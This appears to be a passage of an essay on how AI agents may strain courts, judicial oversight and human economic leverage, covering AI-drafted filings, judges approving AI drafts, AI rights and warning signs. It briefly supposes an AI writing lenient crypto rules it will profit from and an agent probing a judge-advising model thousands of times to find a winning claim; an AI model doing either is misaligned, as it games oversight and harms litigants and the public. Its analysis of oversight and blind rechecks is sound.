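Judges have begun to limit how much of their time litigants can take up. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). In November, a Florida appeal court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf after he allegedly swamped a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

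AI agents that can bring their own claims could add many more court cases. If a court can decide 10,000 cases a year and receives 15,000, the backlog reaches 20,000 after four years, and a new claimant waits two years. A supplier that has taken a $30,000 deposit can use those two years to move its money out of the court's reach.

The threat to sue becomes less informative too. David Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, explains that a lawyer's letter used to show that a customer had the money and will to pursue a claim. Now anyone can produce one for free, so companies look for signals that are harder to fake, such as an actual complaint to a regulator. He concludes that small claims courts and regulators become the bottleneck, and that funding them better would make sense. Likewise, if every AI agent threatens to sue over every late delivery, suppliers will respond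 only to those that can get a hearing.

AI systems are less able to take over difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model in an October 2026 test fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of legal work by agents. They work for a company that sells legal benchmarks, though this one isn't theirs. Models have improved quickly, so the figure may not stay low for long.

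### Who decides when AI helps the judge?

Courts can use AI to handle a rise in AI-written claims. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool in their work and 30% using AI for legal research. Kolt adds that some judges have used AI to help draft opinions. Legislators also use AI. A Brazilian city passed an AI-drafted law in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to draft laws nationally.

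A model might be a good judge in some respects. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model decided the same cases as human judges, under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges, but its strict approach resembled that of law students, so it is unclear whether this made it a better judge.

Strictness would help honest traders predict the result, but it would also help an agent that has searched the rules for a gap. Many of the tools courts could use against such an agent are loose standards, including public policy, abuse of a company's liability shield, and what a buyer should have known about a 12-cent price. A strict judge would probably use these tools less.

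A human can keep formal authority but have little real influence. A judge who has to approve 2,000 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. In practice, control then belongs to whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which cases go to a person. That might be a court administrator, a government or the company that sells the model.

Kolt sees a further problem in the small number of leading models. If one model drafts the law, the claim and the judgment, its mistakes all favour the same side. Suppose it wrongly favours large platforms in 2% of ten million disputes over $218 orders. Customers would lose $43.6 million in total, but none would lose enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Few may object. Hoffman cites American health insurance, where fewer than 1% of people with denied claims appealed in 2023, although most of those who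 did appeal won.

AI systems that write rules can also have a conflict of interest. In Kolt's example, an AI system writes lenient cryptocurrency rules because it, or other AI systems, will trade under them. No evidence shows that a model has done this in a real legislature or court. An agent could also test versions of its claim thousands of times against the model that will advise the judge, then file the one that wins most often.

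Courts could keep some control cheaply by having humans re-decide a random sample of disputes without seeing the AI's answer. In the example above, 500 such cases would contain about ten errors in favour of platforms. This works only if the sample is truly random and a human can order the court to replace the model.

### Would people still have anything to bargain with?

Salib and Goldstein expect people to gain from an economy of free AI workers. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that AI systems with human-level abilities and some goals of their own will work badly as property. Such systems would have little reason to make an effort or reveal an invention, because their owners would take the proceeds. Owners would also keep them out of the most valuable jobs. For instance, OpenAI would be very unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic.

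Their main evidence is the history of forced labour. One study they cite found that ending Russian serfdom raised total output by nearly 18%. They accept that AI systems with property rights would consume resources that people could otherwise have had, perhaps half of everything. But they expect faster growth to eventually make up for this.

If the economy grows at 6% a year with AI rights and 3% without them, and people keep half of the larger economy, their half will exceed all of the smaller economy after about 24 years. If their share instead keeps shrinking by more than about 2.8% a year, what they have will never catch up with the smaller economy, however large the economy with AI rights becomes.

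The comparison with serfdom has a weakness here. The 18% includes the income of the former serfs, who correspond to the AI systems in the analogy. AI systems also may not need wages to work hard, since developers can train them to do so.

In an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's work, readers asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The two replied that much depends on whether humans keep at least a comparative advantage in producing something, meaning that the AI's time is better spent on other work. They also mentioned cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards services that machines haven't made cheaper. Comparative advantage guarantees people some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. If ten cents of computing does an hour of human work, nobody will pay a human much more than ten cents for that hour.

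To address inequality, they propose taxing large fortunes, whoever holds them, and redistributing the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem to the state, because people who live on redistributed AI income would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Human incomes would also depend on courts being able to compel AI-run businesses to pay the tax. If that power is already fading, granting the rights first and relying on taxes later would be very risky.

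### Signs that the leverage is eroding

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and their role in legal processes. For court enforcement, the most direct measure is the share of agent trade with no enforceable claim. A claim is enforceable if the side that loses out could name a defendant, a court would accept the contract, and there would be assets the court could reach.

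It is important to measure this by value. Suppose agents make a million ten-cent purchases without an enforceable claim and ten stock orders of $60,000 with one. Almost 100% of the deals have no claim behind them, but only 14% of the money does. Today's known agent payments in crypto are mostly of the ten-cent kind, so a high count says little. Four other signs would say more:

- **Credit without courts.** Anonymous agents start giving each other sixty days to pay, with nothing locked up as security. This would mean they had found a substitute for what courts do best.
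- **A shrinking price gap.** A manufacturer might charge an identified buyer $30 for a scale and an anonymous agent $31.50. The 5% difference is a rough price for being able to sue, and if it disappears, a court adds little to the deal.
- **Unpaid judgments.** Creditors win against AI-run companies but collect a falling share of what courts award them. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide, because it also falls when the threat of a lawsuit works well.
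- **Judges who stop disagreeing.** Human judges change fewer and fewer AI drafts, while blind rechecks keep finding the same number of errors.
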